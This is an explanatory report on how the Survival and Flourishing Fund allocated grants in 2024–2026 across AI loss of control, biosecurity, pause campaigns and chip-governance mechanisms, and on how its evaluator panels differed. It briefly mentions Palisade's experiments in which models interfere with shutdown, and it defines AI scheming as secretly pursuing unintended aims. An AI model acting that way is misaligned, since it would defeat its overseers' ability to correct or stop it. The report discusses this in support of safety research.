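This might mean that Tallinn, or the Recommenders he trusted most, lost interest in the subject. It seems at least as likely that Moskovitz funded the biology grants instead. But even with both donors included, the money for biological risks fell from $2.31M to $1.62M while the round almost doubled.

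Biological grants may also address AI risk. One Recommender might support SecureDNA's screening because a chatbot could help an amateur design a virus, while another might support it to stop a state laboratory that uses no AI. The grant and the screening would be the same in both cases, so the list of grants doesn't show which threat the money was meant to address.

### Fertility and longevity

Some grants are for flourishing rather than survival. In 2025 the fund recommended $667,000 for the fertility company Ovelle Bio, despite the disendorsements. It also recommended $220,000 for the Vitalism Charity Project, which campaigns for much longer human lives. The project had already received a Speculation Grant of $340,000 and could keep the excess, so the two recipients stood to get about $1.0M in total rather than the recommended $0.89M.

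The fund made no comparable grants in 2024. In 2026 longevity received considerably more, with $1.36M for the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and $753,000 for Less Death, the charity that had received the Vitalism money the year before. Moskovitz supplied 90% of this, and most of Tallinn's contribution was a pledge that depended on outside donations. No 2026 grant is clearly for fertility.

Grants for fertility and longevity are a small share of SFF's total, but in 2025 the fund recommended almost 30 times as much for them as for work on catastrophes that involve neither AI nor biology.

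### How much of it depended on other donors?

The $9.71M of Matching Pledges in 2025 was spread unevenly across the risks. The individual pledges that SFF lists add up to $8.83M, and the remaining $0.88M had earlier been awarded as Speculation Grants. Of the $8.83M, $4.03M went to the 14 grants for loss of control. These pledges made 58% of that group's money conditional, compared with 15% for policy, oversight and security. None of the listed pledges were for biological risks, fertility or longevity.

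If nobody had raised any money towards the listed pledges, loss of control would have received $2.93M, about 11% of what was left, and biological risks would have received 9%. This is an extreme case, because established groups like MIRI and METR can usually find other donors. Still, the money for loss of control was less certain than it appears from the totals. Applicants were partly responsible for this, since they chose whether to accept a pledge.

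In 2026, pledges made up $9.0M of Tallinn's share, or 26%. The proportion was 38% for loss of control, mostly because of a $1.43M pledge to METR.

### What does "general support" pay for?

All 88 purposes listed for 2025 begin with "General support". This normally lets the recipient spend the money on anything within its mission, including rent and salaries. Some purposes name a particular team, such as RAND's centre, so the money can't go to RAND's work on unrelated subjects. But they don't specify which risk the team should work on.

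Unrestricted funding is often a sensible way to support small organisations. AI changes quickly, and a group that promised a year ago to study a particular model might do better to study a newer one. But unrestricted funding also makes it impossible to work out from SFF's list how much money went to each risk. If the Centre for Long-Term Resilience gets $565,000 and spends a third of its budget on biosecurity, one could assign $188,000 to biological risks. But the grant might have let it hire an AI specialist it otherwise couldn't afford, in which case all the extra money went to AI. Even a grant restricted to biosecurity wouldn't show which risk received the extra money, because it could free up other funds that the Centre then spends on AI.

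Organisations also change what they work on. JuanGarcia counted only their work from the previous two years, partly because he had seen many earlier grantees move mainly into AI. A classification based on older mission statements would overstate how varied the grants are, and one based on this year's projects may also soon be out of date.

Even a more specific purpose can leave it unclear which risk a grant addresses. The 2026 list gives Apollo Research's purpose as "AI scheming and governance work". Scheming means that an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend, which is close to what Tallinn fears most. Governance could range from rules for testing such systems to limits on the power of the companies that own them. Apollo is in the table under loss of control because it's best known for its research on scheming, but the list doesn't show how it will divide the $315,000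 between the two.

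## How much money goes to a pause or to hardware governance?

Between 2024 and 2026, about $2.7M of Tallinn's money went to organisations that publicly call for a halt to frontier AI, and about $4.5M went to tools for securing AI chips or checking how people use them. Together, these amounts make up 7% of the $108M in grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists from him for those years. Including organisations whose warnings, polls or policy research might help bring about either measure raises the share to about 22%.

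These totals include the Initiative Committee's grants and the separate 2024 chip round, because most of the hardware money came from those two sources. The 2026 figures are again based on the assumption that the amounts are listed in the same order as the donors' names.

### Who publicly asks for a halt?

A strict count includes only organisations that ask governments or companies to stop. In 2025 the only clear case is MIRI, with $1,607,000, or 4.7% of the round. MIRI wants an international agreement that stops anyone from building superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely. Such an agreement would go much further than the six-month pause Tallinn backed in 2023, because it would have no end date and would bind every country.

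In 2026 the strict count includes only PauseAI, a campaign that organises volunteers to protest and lobby politicians for a halt. Tallinn gave $1,017,000 to PauseAI Global and $38,000 to PauseAI Deutschland, together 3.1% of his share of the round. Moskovitz gave PauseAI Global another $480,000. In 2024 the only clear case is again MIRI, which received $54,000.

Some older grants went to people who argue that nobody can control advanced AI. If they're right, a short pause wouldn't help and only a permanent halt would. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $170,000 in 2022 for a project called Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs, $274,000 in 2023 for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's group in Louisville, and $135,000 in 2024 for a project called AGI Inherent Non-Safety. The strict count leaves these out because they support an argument rather than a campaign. Including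 the 2024 project would raise that year's figure from $54,000 to $189,000, still only 0.5% of Tallinn's listed grants.

### Whose work could support one?

A wide count adds organisations that could make a pause more likely without asking for one.

- The AI Policy Institute ($1,635,000 in 2025) polls Americans about AI. A poll in which most voters want slower development gives a politician some cover for supporting a pause, but it gives the same cover for milder rules.
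- Palisade Research ($1,133,000) runs experiments in which current models misbehave, including tests where a model interferes with an attempt to shut it down.
- The AI Futures Project ($2,035,000) wrote *AI 2027*. The ending in which humanity survives begins with a slowdown, though *AI 2027* is a forecast and not a policy proposal.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($772,000) lobbies for AI safety laws. It supported California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and be able to shut those models down. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill would not have stopped anyone from training a bigger model.

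The table also includes the Center for AI Safety, because it published the one-sentence statement on extinction. It leaves out one of the Center's grants, which was for work on export controls and belongs under hardware governance.

| Organisation | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, Tallinn | 2026, Moskovitz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | $0.05M | $1.61M | none | none |
| PauseAI Global and PauseAI Deutschland | none | none | $1.06M | $0.48M |
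| AI Policy Institute | $0.44M | $1.64M | none | none |
| Palisade Research | $0.59M | $1.13M | $0.48M | $1.36M |
| AI Futures Project | $0.51M | $2.04M | $1.31M | none |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | $4.77M | $1.06M | $0.49M | none |
| Strict count | $0.05M (0.1%) | $1.61M (4.7%) | $1.06M (3.1%) | $0.48M (1.7%) |
| Wide count | $6.35M (16%) | $7.47M (22%) | $3.33M (10%) | $1.84M (6%) |

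The wide count could also include three other groups. In 2025, Encode AI, which campaigns for AI laws, received $516,000; the Center for Humane Technology received $468,000; and CivAI, which shows people what current AI can do, received $600,000. Adding them would raise the 2025 share from 22% to 26%.

The strict count is probably the better guide to how much money supports a pause. An organisation that warns about extinction may conclude that companies should test their models more carefully, or that America should stay ahead of China, and the second conclusion works against a pause. But the strict count misses some support. Tallinn now thinks politicians won't act until voters demand it, and on that view Palisade's experiments may do more for a pause than another petition.

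In 2026, Tallinn's strict total fell by about a third, while his wide total fell by more than half, mainly because the AI Policy Institute and MIRI are not on that year's list. Moskovitz provided a large part of Palisade's funding, so Palisade received more in 2026 than in 2025.

### Did the matched money arrive?

Most of the strict count for 2025 depended on other donors. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced the round, $1,392,000 of MIRI's grant and $928,000 of Palisade's were Matching Pledges, which would match outside donations dollar for dollar. MIRI had until 31 December 2025 to raise those donations, and Palisade had until 31 March 2026.

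The conditional part later grew. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) current list marks MIRI's whole $1,607,000 as a pledge, and $1,123,000 of Palisade's $1,133,000. The increases roughly match the Speculation Grants the two had already won, $215,000 for MIRI and $205,000 for Palisade, so SFF had apparently added that money to the pledges.

Both deadlines have passed, but SFF doesn't publish which pledges its grantees have claimed. If MIRI had raised nothing, the strict count for 2025 would be zero. If it raised the full amount, it received more than $3.2M from the pledge and the donations that unlocked it, though some of those donors would surely have given to MIRI anyway. PauseAI's 2026 grants carry no such condition, so the money is more certain than in 2025, although the strict count is lower.

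### ControlAI and other routes

The 2025 list includes neither PauseAI nor ControlAI, a London group that lobbies politicians to prohibit superintelligence. PauseAI received a million dollars a year later, which is a good reason not to read its absence in 2025 as a rejection. ControlAI doesn't appear in any round since 2019 or among the Initiative Committee's grants. It may never have applied, it may have failed to persuade a Speculator or a Recommender, or Tallinn may support it through direct gifts, which the list doesn't cover.

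The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter, is a clearer example of funding for a pause that SFF's list can't show. The institute last received money through SFF's rounds in the second half of 2020, when Tallinn contributed $347,000, more than two years before the letter. It has since appeared on the list as a Funder, so it evidently no longer needs SFF's grants to campaign.

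### Why does a halt depend on chips?

MIRI's proposed international agreement shows why someone who wants a pause should also care about hardware. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system. The two governments don't trust each other, so each would need a way to check that the other was keeping to the limit. Inspecting released models wouldn't be enough, because a government could train a model in secret and never release it.

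A limit on computation becomes checkable once one works out how many chips somebody would need to break it. Take a cap of 10²⁴ operations per training run as an example. A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 79 years on one chip

With 16 chips it would take five years, with 1,000 chips 29 days, and with 10,000 about three days. So inspectors can mostly ignore people with a handful of chips, but they have to know about every cluster of a thousand. Enforcing a rule about training therefore requires knowing who owns chips, where they are and what they are running, so MIRI's agreement relies on tracking AI chips and verifying their use.

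Limiting chips alone can't make a halt last, because better training methods would gradually make any fixed cap on computing power too loose. MIRI's agreement would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban is much harder to enforce, because a thousand chips need a building and a power supply, while a few people could develop a better training method in secret.

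This makes hardware governance close to a requirement for an international pause, but people can want the hardware for quite different reasons. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, made its own call for hardware projects. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* gives a possible treaty between the United States and China as one use. Another is a chip that can prove where it is, which would help the American government enforce its export controls. Such a chip helps a pause if both countries want one, but otherwise it mostly helps one country stay ahead of the other.

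### A chip that enforces a rule

In 2024 SFF ran a separate round for one kind of hardware governance, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. FlexHEG is meant to build rules into the chip so that a forbidden computation never starts. According to SFF's *Application Announcement* (2024), a rule could limit the size of training runs, require a licence for large ones, or force developers to run standard safety tests during training. The mechanism would go only into the powerful chips that data centres use, not into personal computers.

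From the parts that the announcement lists, a flexHEG would work roughly as follows.

1. The parties to an agreement settle on a rule, for example that no training run may exceed a certain number of operations without a licence. They sign it with their cryptographic keys.
2. They broadcast the signed rule to the chips. Each device has a small secure processor next to its main one. The secure processor checks the signatures and installs the rule only if they are valid.
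3. A developer sends the device a program. An interlock forces every instruction to go through the secure processor before the main processor can load it.
4. The secure processor checks the program against the rule, using other inputs such as a licence if it needs them. A permitted program runs normally, and a forbidden one doesn't run at all.
5. If somebody opens the device or tries to bypass the interlock, a tamper detector disables it. The device has its own offline power source, so unplugging it first doesn't help.

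The word "flexible" refers to the second step. Nobody knows which rules will make sense in five years, and replacing millions of chips for every change would be impractical, so the parties can send new rules to existing chips.

Information flows almost entirely towards the chips. The owner doesn't have to report what the chips are computing, and no data leaves without the owner's permission. SFF argues that this would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. That matters for an agreement between rivals, because neither would want the other's inspectors in its most advanced data centres.

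A limit on a whole training run is harder to enforce than the steps suggest, because a developer could split the run across thousands of chips so that each one stays below the limit. The chips would need to keep a shared count that nobody can falsify, or the rule would have to restrict how many of them can work together. Chips that companies have already bought contain no such mechanism, so somebody would still have to find and count them.

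### Could a government break it?

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that SFF asked applicants to read, makes the case for this engineering. It argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that no serious attempt to break the rules will succeed, including attempts by other governments.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund concedes that a state could probably defeat the protection on a single chip. It aims only to make this too expensive at scale, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. The total cost of breaking *n* chips is

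*n* × (*a* + (1 − *p*) × *k*) ÷ *p*

where *a* is the cost of one attempt, *p* is its chance of success, and *k* is the price of the chip that a failed attempt destroys. Suppose an attempt costs $10,000 and works half the time, and a chip costs $30,000. Each unlocked chip then costs $50,000 on top of its price, and 20,000 of them cost $1 billion.

Those numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest a limit to what the hardware can do alone. A billion dollars would deter most companies, which would also face legal consequences. It might not deter a government that thought superintelligence would decide who runs the world, especially if Tallinn is roughly right that the world already spends $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. But an attack on 20,000 chips would be hard to hide, so tamper protection and traditional intelligence gathering would probably reinforce each other.

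Another worry is who controls the keys. If every party must sign a new rule, any one of them can block a stricter limit when the danger grows. If a majority is enough, it could switch off a rival's chips. SFF acknowledges the risk of regulatory overreach in its announcement and asks for open-source designs that outsiders can audit. Audits can show that the mechanism follows the signatories' rules, but they can't guarantee that the signatories will agree on good ones. So someone who fears concentrated power more than extinction could reasonably oppose a mechanism that Tallinn would welcome.

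### What the 2024 round bought

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $1M to $4M in this round, and the total came to $4.1M. *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $2.7M from Tallinn, $1M from the Future of Life Institute and $0.4M from Blake Borgeson, a biotechnology entrepreneur.

| Recipient | Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Borgeson |
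| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earendil, two projects | $1,229,000 | none | $113,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | none | $135,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | none | $85,000 |
| University of Southern California | none | $493,000 | $19,000 |
| Oregon State University | none | $254,000 | $17,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | none | $209,000 | $24,000 |
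| Mila | none | $23,000 | $6,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | none | $21,000 | $1,000 |

Tallinn's money all went to companies, while the institute's went to universities and non-profits. This may just be because charities usually find it simpler to fund other charities. Still, it left Tallinn funding most of the engineering firms, which seem more likely than universities to turn a design into a product.

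SFF wanted compelling prototypes within 12 months. It measured progress by technology readiness level, a nine-step scale. Most of the components were at levels 2 to 4, between a concept and a laboratory test, and the target was 6 to 7, a prototype that works in realistic conditions. SFF said it would consider paying extra for early completion, and it required grantees to publish their designs openly, except where publication might help an attacker.

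SFF doesn't say in its announcements whether the teams reached that target. TamperSec impressed later evaluators enough to receive $598,000 in 2026 for "hardware security for AI verification and model weight protection". Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has stolen the model. Earendil and Amodo Design haven't received another listed grant. They may have failed, found investors, or not applied for one.

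In addition to the round, the Initiative Committee made four prototype grants worth $0.9M. The committee also gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers chip export controls.

### Hardware grants since then

No comparable programme followed in 2025 or 2026, so hardware projects competed with all other projects for funding. In 2025 the only clear hardware grant was $186,000 to a company called Ulyssean. In 2026 Ulyssean received $92,000 from Tallinn and $246,000 from Moskovitz for "AI verification and security tools".

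The largest new hardware grant of 2026 went to Trustless TEE, with $344,000 from Tallinn and $830,000 from Moskovitz. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. Users normally have to trust that the manufacturer built it honestly. The project's name suggests a version that doesn't require this trust, which would suit an agreement between countries that don't trust each other's chipmakers.

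Some policy organisations also work on controlling computing power, though it is only part of what they do. In its 2024 announcement, SFF referred applicants to RAND's publications on hardware-enabled governance for examples. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center received $1,022,000 in 2025. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ($572,000) has studied how to verify where chips are, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative ($311,000) has studied how countries could verify agreements about AI. Security Level 5, which received $34,000 from Tallinn and $405,000 from Moskovitz in 2026, takes its name from the strictest level in RAND's scheme for protecting model weights.

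| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, Tallinn | 2026, Moskovitz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip security and verification | $3.60M (9%) | $0.19M (0.5%) | $0.71M (2%) | $1.40M (5%) |
| The same, plus computing policy and model security | $4.08M (10%) | $2.09M (6%) | $0.75M (2%) | $2.27M (8%) |

The 2024 column covers only Tallinn's money. The lower row counts each grant in full, so it is surely too high for 2025, when about half of the money went to RAND. But it leaves out the Centre for the Governance of AI, which works on computing power among many other subjects. Including it would raise the 2025 share to 8% and Tallinn's 2026 share to 5%.

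SFF doesn't describe the work of Oath Technologies, one of its 2026 grantees. If Oath makes security hardware, the narrow share of Tallinn's money for that year would rise from 2% to 10%.

Tallinn's funding that was clearly for hardware fell by 95% after 2024 and only partly recovered, although he still seems to believe that chips are the easiest part of AI to govern. Timing explains some of the drop, since a team with a 12-month grant from the end of 2024 had less reason to apply in 2025. Longview Philanthropy also entered the field, and its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* announced a budget of $2M to $10M. The lower figure is more than ten times what Ulyssean received.

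### Does the law keep charities from campaigning?

American charities may lobby, but only up to a limit. A charity that chooses the tax code's numerical test may spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of annual expenditure on its charitable work, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1M. For a charity that spends $5M a year, this comes to

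$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $175,000 = $400,000

Only a quarter of that, $100,000, may go to "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a particular law.

The limit on lobbying applies only to attempts to influence specific legislation. A charity can publish a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, run experiments or call for a pause in general terms without using any of its allowance. A treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representative starts to negotiate it. MIRI can therefore promote its proposed agreement quite freely for now, but would face a tighter limit once negotiations began.

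Organisations that want to lobby more can set up a separate body, which is why the Center for AI Safety has an Action Fund. Donors can't deduct gifts to such a body from their taxes, but SFF's rounds still recommended $1.6M for the Action Fund in 2024 and $772,000 in 2025. Almost all of SFF's grants are for general support rather than earmarked for lobbying, which also leaves recipients free to use their own lobbying allowances.

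PauseAI receives its money through a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI. According to its call for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund can recommend grants to charities in any country that the United States doesn't consider an adversary. A non-profit applicant needs charity status or a charity that will receive the money on its behalf, and an individual needs such a sponsor too. The fund's paperwork may be a bigger obstacle for activists than the lobbying rules, because a loose group of protesters could easily lack both charity status and a sponsor.

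### Or did too few projects apply?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't publish unsuccessful applications, so outsiders can't count the pause campaigns it turned down. The 2025 round offers some evidence, though, because SFF calculated where an extra $5M or $15M would have gone if Tallinn or someone else had provided it. The figures come from the Recommenders' curves and include organisations that got nothing in the actual round.

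| Organisation | 2025 recommendation | With $5M more | With $15M more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | +$30,000 | +$160,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | +$40,000 | +$460,000 |
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | +$20,000 | +$220,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | +$90,000 | +$840,000 |
| RAND's centre | $1,022,000 | +$110,000 | +$360,000 |
| Ulyssean | $186,000 | +$40,000 | +$260,000 |

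An extra $15M would have increased the round by 43% but MIRI's grant by only 10%, because the Recommenders who liked MIRI had already given it nearly as much as they thought it could use well. More money from Tallinn would therefore have added little to the strict count, unless he had also shifted it to different Recommenders.

No new pause campaign appears among the organisations that would have benefited. SFF left out additions that were both below $100,000 and below 10% of what the applicant asked for, so a small addition for a pause campaign might be missing. If none is missing, either no eligible pause campaign applied in 2025 or the Recommenders valued dozens of other projects more than any that did. PauseAI's success a year later fits either explanation, because the applicants, the Recommenders and the amount of money had all changed.

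For hardware, though, a lack of applicants probably doesn't explain the drop to $186,000 in 2025. When SFF advertised for chip projects in 2024, it found enough of them to exceed its own upper estimate. Ulyssean would have more than doubled its funding with the extra $15M, so the Recommenders thought it could use the money but preferred other projects. By 2025, SFF had stopped asking specifically for hardware projects and reserving money for them, and in an open competition the Recommenders mostly preferred other work.

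## Who are the evaluators, and do different panels fund different things?

Twelve people made the choices in 2025, and nine of them let the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publish their names. Two Main Track Recommenders and one Freedom Track Recommender stayed anonymous. SFF announced only names and tracks, so the last two columns below are based on what these people were publicly known for at the time.

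| Recommender | Track | Work | Published views on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malo Bourgon | Main | chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | wants governments to agree on a halt |
| Nate Soares | Main | president of MIRI | co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone |
| Nathan Labenz | Main | host of the podcast Cognitive Revolution | keen on using today's AI, wary of much larger systems |
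| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Main | head of the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme at Cambridge University | takes extinction seriously, warns against an AI race with China |
| Nell Watson | Freedom | engineer and writer on AI ethics | wants AI systems to follow human values |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Freedom | full-time blogger, head of the policy group Balsa Research | mainly wants to stop AI from killing everyone |
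| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Fairness | philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University | thinks many smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe |
| Bálint Gyevnár | Fairness | AI researcher with a doctorate from Edinburgh | thinks AI safety covers far more than extinction |
| Irene Solaiman | Fairness | policy head at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models | studies AI's social effects and how openly to release models |

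The Fairness Track stands out most. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden takeover by a superintelligence from a slow build-up of disruptions, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic damage, that eventually leaves society unable to recover. Someone who expects the slow version can believe that funding work on present-day unfairness helps prevent an existential catastrophe. Tallinn would probably disagree, since he doubts that solving related problems would prevent one.

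Several of the nine already worked closely together. Bourgon and Soares run the same institute, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published together on what AI safety should include. The twelve separate budgets are therefore a bit less independent than they appear.

SFF doesn't give reasons for the anonymity. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Tallinn created SFF largely to take donation decisions out of his own hands, so that he wouldn't have to wonder whether everyone he talked to was after his money. A Recommender who directs several million dollars presumably has the same worry, which is probably one reason for the anonymity.

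### Ties to the grantees

SFF's announcement of the 2025 results doesn't give any rules on conflicts of interest. In 2021, a Recommender with a conflict couldn't fund the organisation concerned or join the discussion about it, except to answer colleagues' questions.

The most obvious conflict of interest in 2025 concerns MIRI, because its two leaders, Bourgon and Soares, sat on the Main Track and it received one of the largest grants of the round. But only $46,000 of its $1,607,000 came from the Main Track, and the rest came from the Freedom Track. If the 2021 rule still applied, Bourgon and Soares couldn't have contributed any of MIRI's grant. MIRI was also one of two charities that received money on behalf of the Eisenstat Research Program, a theoretical project that got $593,000, including $251,000 from the Main Track.

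Other Recommenders had smaller ties.

- Zvi is on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, which used to be Lightcone Infrastructure's parent organisation, and he calls himself conflicted about Lightcone. It's his first choice for other people's donations. In 2025 his track gave it $26,000, while the Main Track gave it $1,245,000.
- Balsa received $33,000 in 2024, all of it from the Freedom Track, on which Zvi was serving. It isn't on the 2025 list.
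- Watson helped to found EthicsNet, whose Creed.Space project received $80,000 in 2025. The Freedom Track provided $79,000 of this.
- Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme received $280,000 in 2024, the year before his name appeared among the Recommenders. It isn't on the 2025 list either.

None of this suggests that anyone broke a rule, since colleagues may have made all of these grants without the person concerned. But barring people from funding their own organisation doesn't remove their influence on how much it gets. If a MIRI leader and a Freedom Track Recommender both like the same small research group, and the MIRI leader funds it, the other Recommender has more left for MIRI. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each Recommender's spending changes what the next dollar is worth to the others.

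It's also unclear how the Synthetic Mean, the simulated evaluator that averages everyone's values, handles conflicts. It gave MIRI nothing. The software may have counted the missing valuations of two barred Recommenders as zeros, which would have lowered MIRI's average by a sixth (two out of twelve), or it may have left them out and averaged only the other ten.

In 2026, outside organisations with interests of their own also began to comment on proposed grants. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which handles SFF's operations, reserves the right to refuse to process a grant that it thinks would do more harm than good. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC asked nine organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and mark each as positive or negative, or abstain. Four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, the Foundation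 for American Innovation and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

The first three of these received recommendations for almost $2.0M between them in 2025, so SFC is asking grantees about organisations that may compete with them for the same money. These grantees also know the field better than most people SFC could ask. The panel's opinions aren't binding. SFC first told Speculators and Recommenders that the panel could approve or veto grants, a mistake for which its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility. Recommenders typically see only the number of positive and negative opinions, while SFC staff and Funders can see who gave them.

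SFC's right to refuse grants matters more than the panel, because no Recommender can block a colleague's grant. SFC hasn't published how many grants it refused in 2026 or whether Tallinn funded any of them another way.

### What did each panel pay for?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund breaks down each 2025 recommendation by contributor. The last three rows below sort grants by risk the same way as before.

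| | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | $14.97M | $13.99M | $1.8M | $3.58M |
| Grants it contributed to (of 88) | 60 | 71 | 21 | 31 |
| Largest contribution | AI Futures Project, $1.53M | MIRI, $1.56M | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), $0.32M | FAR AI, $0.68M |
| Second largest | SecureDNA, $1.42M | PIBBSS, $1.00M | AI & Democracy Foundation, $0.20M | GovAI, $0.43M |
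| Third largest | Lightcone Infrastructure, $1.25M | RAND's centre, $0.75M | Cornell lab and FAR AI, $0.17M each | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, $0.40M |
| Loss of control | 10% | 28% | 11% | 37% |
| Biological risks | 15% | 1% | none | none |
| Concentrated power and unfairness | none | 1% | 20% | none |

The Freedom Track contributed 56% of all the money that went to organisations working mainly on loss of control. It also gave these organisations a larger share of its own money than the Main Track did, mostly because of MIRI. Without MIRI, that share would be 19%, still almost twice the Main Track's. The Main Track provided 94% of the money for biological risks.

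These differences are easy to exaggerate. MIRI, Palisade Research, the AI Policy Institute and the AI Futures Project all warn about AI or help others do so.

| | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $958,000 | $584,000 | $0 | $93,000 |
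| AI Futures Project | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 | $144,000 |
| Sum | $3.01M | $2.95M | $0 | $0.45M |

The Main and Freedom Tracks gave these four almost the same total, about a fifth of each track's money, but divided it differently. Part of the difference might come from the panels taking turns, since one panel has less reason to fund what the other has already paid for. So the Main Track's large contribution to the AI Futures Project doesn't mean that the Freedom Track cared less about it. In the 2024 round, Zvi judged the project the strongest case for immediate funding, at least among applicants with whom he had no conflict of interest, and the Freedom Track paid for 70% of its grant.

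The Fairness Track gave nothing to any of the four. It had only $1.8M, so its members could have valued all four and still preferred to spend on projects that nobody else would fund. That explanation is less convincing for 2024, when the four received only about $1.3M in total and MIRI only $54,000. The Fairness Track had $2.26M that year and again gave them nothing, so it probably does have different priorities. Solaiman is the only member whom SFF named in both years.

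In 2024 the Fairness Track spent about half of its money on university groups, including $365,000 for the Berkeley professor Emma Pierson and $326,000 for an AI governance laboratory at Brown University. In 2025 it gave more to established AI safety organisations. Its largest contribution went to GovAI, which the Main Track didn't fund, and it gave $170,000 to FAR AI, more than the Main and Freedom Tracks gave together.

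The Synthetic Mean then supplied 74% of FAR AI's $919,000, 57% of GovAI's $756,000, and just over half of the grant to the Tarbell Center, which trains and supports journalists who cover AI. The three organisations received 42% of everything it gave.

FAR AI and GovAI seem to have been widely liked second choices. Both had accepted large Matching Pledges at the lowest rate, 0.25x, which could have raised everyone's valuations of them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because only two other applicants chose that rate, and the Synthetic Mean gave Lightcone $40,000 and the Effective Institutions Project nothing.

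The pledges make the figures a less exact record of what people thought. Zvi says he gave the Effective Institutions Project less than he would have liked in hindsight, because of quirks in how the matching worked and his attempts to adjust his curves for them.

### Why did the Freedom Track direct so much?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2M to $4M, but the track directed three and a half times the upper figure. SFF reports the difference without explaining it.

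Its rounds often exceed their estimates. In the first half of 2023 it distributed $21M instead of an expected $10M, and in 2024 it distributed $19.86M instead of $5M to $15M. The 2025 round as a whole also went well over. If every track had grown in proportion to its upper estimate, the Freedom Track would have directed

($4M ÷ $20M) × $34.33M ≈ $6.9M

So the size of the round can explain roughly half of the $13.99M. The rest is specific to this track.

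| Share of the money recommended | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main Track | 62% | 44% |
| Freedom Track | 17% | 41% |
| Fairness Track | 12% | 5% |
| Synthetic Mean | 9% | 10% |

A large number of applications about freedom doesn't explain this well. Applications that flagged freedom, with or without fairness, received $11.82M from all panels combined. Even if the Freedom Track provided all of that, it also gave at least $2.2M to applications without the flag. The Fairness Track, by contrast, provided at most $1.8M of the $14.31M that went to applications that flagged fairness.

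The applicants' growing needs probably helped. Zvi found even more high-quality applications in 2025 than in 2024, and many organisations were growing beyond what SFF could support. But this applied to all the panels, and the Fairness Track directed less than in 2024, so the main cause was probably Tallinn's willingness to let the Freedom Track's members spend more.

A bigger budget doesn't explain MIRI's grant either. The Freedom Track's total rose to about four times its 2024 level, but its contribution to MIRI rose to 29 times. Zvi and Watson served on the panel both times. The anonymous third member may have changed, or the panel may have had a higher opinion of MIRI's new strategy or its plans for the money.

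### Is "Freedom" a misleading name?

The Freedom Track's stated objectives for 2026 include avoiding concentrations of authority, protecting free speech, privacy and private property, and preserving self-governing territories so that people can try different ways of regulating technology. The Fairness Track's objectives include giving the global majority more say over AI, resisting monopolies, preventing abuses that arise from discrimination, and widening access to the technology.

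Some grants fit these purposes well. In 2024 the Freedom Track gave $119,000 to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules. At least two Recommenders publicly disendorsed that grant. In 2025 the track gave $100,000 to the Plurality Institute, which studies technology for cooperation and democracy. But its largest contributions went to MIRI's campaign against superintelligence, PIBBSS's research programmes and RAND's work on AI and national security.

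The simpler explanation is that the Recommenders funded what they thought was important, though one can also connect all of these to freedom, since extinction would end it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that in 2025 the Recommenders crossed track boundaries "substantially", which made the distinctions between tracks less meaningful. The rules allow this, because every panel can fund every eligible application.

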